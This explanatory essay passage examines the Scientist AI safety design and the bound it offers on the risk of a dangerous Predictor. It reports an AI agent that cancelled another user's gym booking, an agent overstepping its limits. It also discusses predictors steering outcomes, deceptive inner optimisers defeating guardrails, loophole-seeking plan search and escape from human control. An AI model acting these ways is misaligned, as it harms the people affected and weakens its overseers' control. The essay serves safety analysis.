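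The rule allows the Predictor to learn about consequences. It can learn that alarming forecasts cause bank runs, and it can predict the effects of its own answers. Developers may also add the results of old forecasts to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records. If those records include the published forecast, the new Predictor could learn that a forecast of 60% raised the failure rate to 80%, not just that such banks fail 80% of the time.

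Bengio and colleagues also state the rule formally, in terms of swapping possible futures that cannot be distinguished based on the past. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line at each moment. If the published forecast gives a step to the right a probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor with a goal could choose the forecasts that steer the counter toward it. To bring the counter to 5, it would forecast 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

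Swapping left and right changes nothing about the past in this example. A predictor that treats both futures alike must therefore give a step to the right from −3 the same probability as a step to the left from +3. The steering predictor violates this requirement because it gives the first step 75% and the second 25%. But a predictor that always pulls the counter back towards zero satisfies it, since the swap leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse. Real choices, such as which of two companies should win a contract, rarely have such symmetries.

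The formal rule also applies to the training process, not to every Predictor it produces, so training could still accidentally result in one that steers.

### How likely is a dangerous accident?

Training starts from random weights and stops before the Predictor's answers are perfect. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that the remaining errors happen to hide a serious harm.

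The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. For each answer, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of that event, and withholds the answer if the rise is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, it raises the odds of the event by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers. For example, if the limit is a doubling and the odds would otherwise be 1 in 10,000, a Predictor that raises them to 3 in 10,000 counts as dangerous.

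The theorem groups Predictors into narrow bands with similar loss. It then says that

p(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest dangerous share in any band among networks with random starting weights. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply any band's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell, and so is the overall share.

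Suppose R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. But if C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 1,000, which does not limit the risk because no probability exceeds 1. The safety case depends on both numbers being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

#### Are dangerous predictors rare?

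The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes its users ill. To allow this, the Predictor would have to misjudge, say, 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

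According to the paper, the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. That would be a bad assumption for a neural network, which produces all its answers from the same weights. A Predictor with a general blind spot for slow manipulation could make all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million had that blind spot, R_shell would be at least about one in a million, however many messages the harm required.

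An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, in which a Predictor's errors form a direction in a space with one dimension for each possible question. If errors were equally likely to point in any direction, and only a few dimensions mattered for the harm, almost no Predictor would have its errors concentrated in those few. According to the appendix, this advantage can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, because many Predictors could then share them.

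The low-loss bands matter most, because a useful Predictor must have a low loss, but they are also the hardest to study. A network with random weights almost never has a low loss, so researchers can't estimate R_shell in these bands by creating random networks and testing them. Networks that predict people well are also the most likely to contain planning machinery, so the dangerous share among them could be much higher than among networks that predict badly.

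#### Does training favour them?

Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training does not reward networks for being dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if something that makes a network easier to train also makes it more likely to underestimate harm. They suggest checking for such links by testing whether the signals available during training predict which networks with similar loss are dangerous.

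Researchers could also search directly for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, for the same reason that sampling can't prove a model has no agency.

### What else has to hold

Even a perfect Predictor might not be safe enough. The theorem measures danger by the best probabilities that could be calculated from the training data, so it doesn't account for hazards that can't be inferred from that data. The guardrail also checks each answer separately, but the effects of answers can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is about a 1% increase in the odds, together they could multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that an honest Predictor behind the guardrail is safe over a whole deployment. They also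 assume that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to push the system towards harm.

The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompts designed to trick the system, groups of Predictors that interact, or agents that developers build on top of a Predictor.

Within these limits, Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that the Predictor might contain an inner optimiser. They reply that the bound doesn't depend on what causes the errors. To do serious harm, an inner optimiser would have to make the guardrail fail in a coordinated way, and a Predictor that did this would already be among the dangerous ones counted in R_shell. This reply is fair as long as R_shell is small, but it gives no extra reason to think that R_shell is small.

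For self-fulfilling forecasts, the design has the Predictor estimate what would happen if the system published each possible answer. A forecast q is consistent if

q = p(event | the system publishes q)

A shaky bank might have two such forecasts, 20% and 99%. The Predictor can report that either would come true if published, and its *Scaffold* chooses between them using a rule that people wrote and can inspect, such as choosing the forecast with less predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies what to do when several self-consistent predictions exist, also places this choice in the Scaffold. The choice still affects whether the bank survives, so the whole system influences the world a little, though by a public rule.

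A harder objection is that the Predictor might have information it doesn't report. AI safety researchers call this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In the Scientist AI design, the Explainer can give a chain of reasons in ordinary sentences, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. The final answer depends on those probabilities, and training penalises reasons that contradict one another. A made-up justification should therefore make the answer less accurate. But Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem, because the network might contain information that it can't put into sentences.

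All of this is theory so far, and the paper reports no experiments. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The full design would also be trained from scratch, because a language model trained to imitate people might already have picked up their drives. As a less expensive first test, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately.

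### Keeping an ordinary predictor and choosing its prompts

Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on inner optimisers, and other researchers have explored an approach that doesn't need a new kind of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how people could use a powerful predictor safely by carefully choosing what to condition it on. For example, a user might describe a situation in which somebody has written a useful research paper, and let the model predict the paper.

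When a predictor is prompted for a brilliant paper, the most likely author may be one it shouldn't imitate. Suppose the predictor estimates that people write 99% of the papers on a subject and a hostile AI writes 1%. If 10% of the people's papers and 50% of the AI's are fairly good, a prompt for a fairly good paper implies a 5% chance that the AI wrote it. If one in 100,000 of the people's papers and one in 100 of the AI's are brilliant, a prompt for a brilliant paper implies a 91% chance that the AI wrote it, so the predictor would mostly write what a hostile AI would write.

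More generally, *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds this kind of risk. It argues that the method can still be useful while the predictor assigns a fairly low probability to a hostile superintelligence already existing, because conditioning on a good outcome can then do much better than hoping for one.

Careful prompting would work with predictors much like those developers already train, but Scientist AI needs a dataset that nobody has shown how to make. Prompting can't help, however, if the predictor is a deceptive agent, a risk that *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists. A Scientist AI would also let the user ask whether a paper's claims are true, instead of asking what a successful author would have written, though somebody would still have to come up with the claims.

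### Building an agent around the predictor

Suppose that everything works and LawZero trains an honest Predictor with no goals of its own. A short program could still use it to get four people to Oslo:

1. The program lists possible next actions, such as booking a train or checking flights. Another model could suggest them.
2. It asks the Predictor how likely the trip is to succeed after each action.
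3. It asks how likely each action is to cause harm, and removes any that exceed a limit.
4. It carries out the remaining action with the best chance of success.
5. It adds the result to a log and starts again.

This is the same kind of loop as V-JEPA 2's planner, with statements in place of camera images. The Predictor only estimates probabilities, but the whole system has agentic capability and pursues whatever goal the user typed in. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues likewise say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next question would make it an agent.

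The Predictor would be unusually good at this job because its developers train it to distinguish the effects of an action from what the action would reveal if somebody else had taken it. Ortega and colleagues identified confusion between the two as a reason imitators make poor agents. Making this distinction keeps the Predictor from being misled by its own forecasts and also makes it a better planner.

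In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that an AI built as a tool might itself recommend that it be made an agent. If a user asks for the best plan to reach almost any goal, the plan should make good use of the available resources, and the AI is one of the most powerful. The best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, since having people consult the AI at every step would have much the same effect.

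One commenter objected that a request with a clear end point gives a tool no reason to create an agent with a lasting goal, just as asking Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't produce directions to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop limits the tool but not the plan it suggests. He called his argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one and said the real question was how far a toy example carries over to real systems.

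Applied to Scientist AI, the argument shows a risk in the questions people ask but provides little evidence about the Predictor's own goals. An honest Predictor might correctly estimate that giving it control of a company would raise profits, without favouring that plan. The risk arises when a person or program asks only which plan would raise profits most and then follows the answer.

#### Is visible agency safer?

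Defenders of Scientist AI accept that people can build agents this way. They argue that agency in a separate program is still safer than agency hidden in a network's weights. People can read the goal in the loop above, log every action the system considers and delete the loop without retraining anything. If training has worked as intended, the Predictor has no goal that would lead it to resist this change. By contrast, any goal a model acquires through reinforcement learning is spread across billions of weights that nobody can yet read reliably.

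Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case where such a check might have helped. According to ABC News, an Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the top of the list, and then couldn't restore the booking. In Lu and Bengio's scheme, the deployment layer would ask the Predictor about likely harms before the agent took a consequential action. The layer could then allow the action, ask a person for approval or do something safer.

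This check is much more likely to fail when a program searches widely for plans. Suppose the program considers a million plans, 1% of them harmful, and the guardrail catches 99.9% of the harmful ones. Ten harmful plans still get through. If breaking rules makes a plan more effective, the program may well pick one of those ten. Bengio and colleagues warn in a 2025 paper that a goal that conflicts with the safety rules may lead a system to find loopholes in them.

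*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from theorems about the computational difficulty of filtering that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. It adds that if the Scientist AI were equally powerful, there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent. This criticism predates the 2026 bound and concerns Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems, so it doesn't address whether the Predictor itself would be safe. A guardrail that blocks most harmful actions would still be useful, and Lu and Bengio recommend combining it with independent checks and monitoring.

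### Would people leave the predictor alone?

Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people towards agents even if tools are safer. People usually want a result, not advice about how to get it, and waiting for their approval slows the process down. If approval takes up half the time of each decision, an infinitely fast AI would only double the overall speed. If the AI needs one second and the person needs a minute, removing the person makes the process 61 times faster.

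People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The Scientist AI design partly addresses this argument, because its guardrail is a program and can check actions without waiting for a person. The check still takes computing time, and it blocks some actions that would have had good results. A company could remove the guardrail to gain an advantage over a more careful competitor.

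Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to think about a problem. He argues that an agent can also do everything a tool can, since it could choose not to act.

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper describes how a Scientist AI could gain some of these advantages. A separate generator would propose experiments likely to settle which of several theories is right, people would run them, and the results would be added to the data for the next round. The 2026 paper also allows the system to search databases and run programs when this makes answers more accurate, as long as the results don't train the Predictor to steer the world. But a generator that picks experiments for the information they will yield is choosing actions for their consequences, though within a narrow range.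 The 2025 paper warns that the generator must not learn to tamper with its sources of information.

It is an open question whether a system limited in this way could keep up with agents that learn freely from the results of their actions. Even if it did nearly as well, developers might be tempted to close the gap by training the Predictor on tasks its Scaffold had completed successfully. One commenter on Armstrong's post asked how to stop people from gradually turning a tool into an agent through small changes that each seem sensible. Training on successful tasks would be one such change, and it would bring back the reward for consequences that Scientist AI is designed to exclude.
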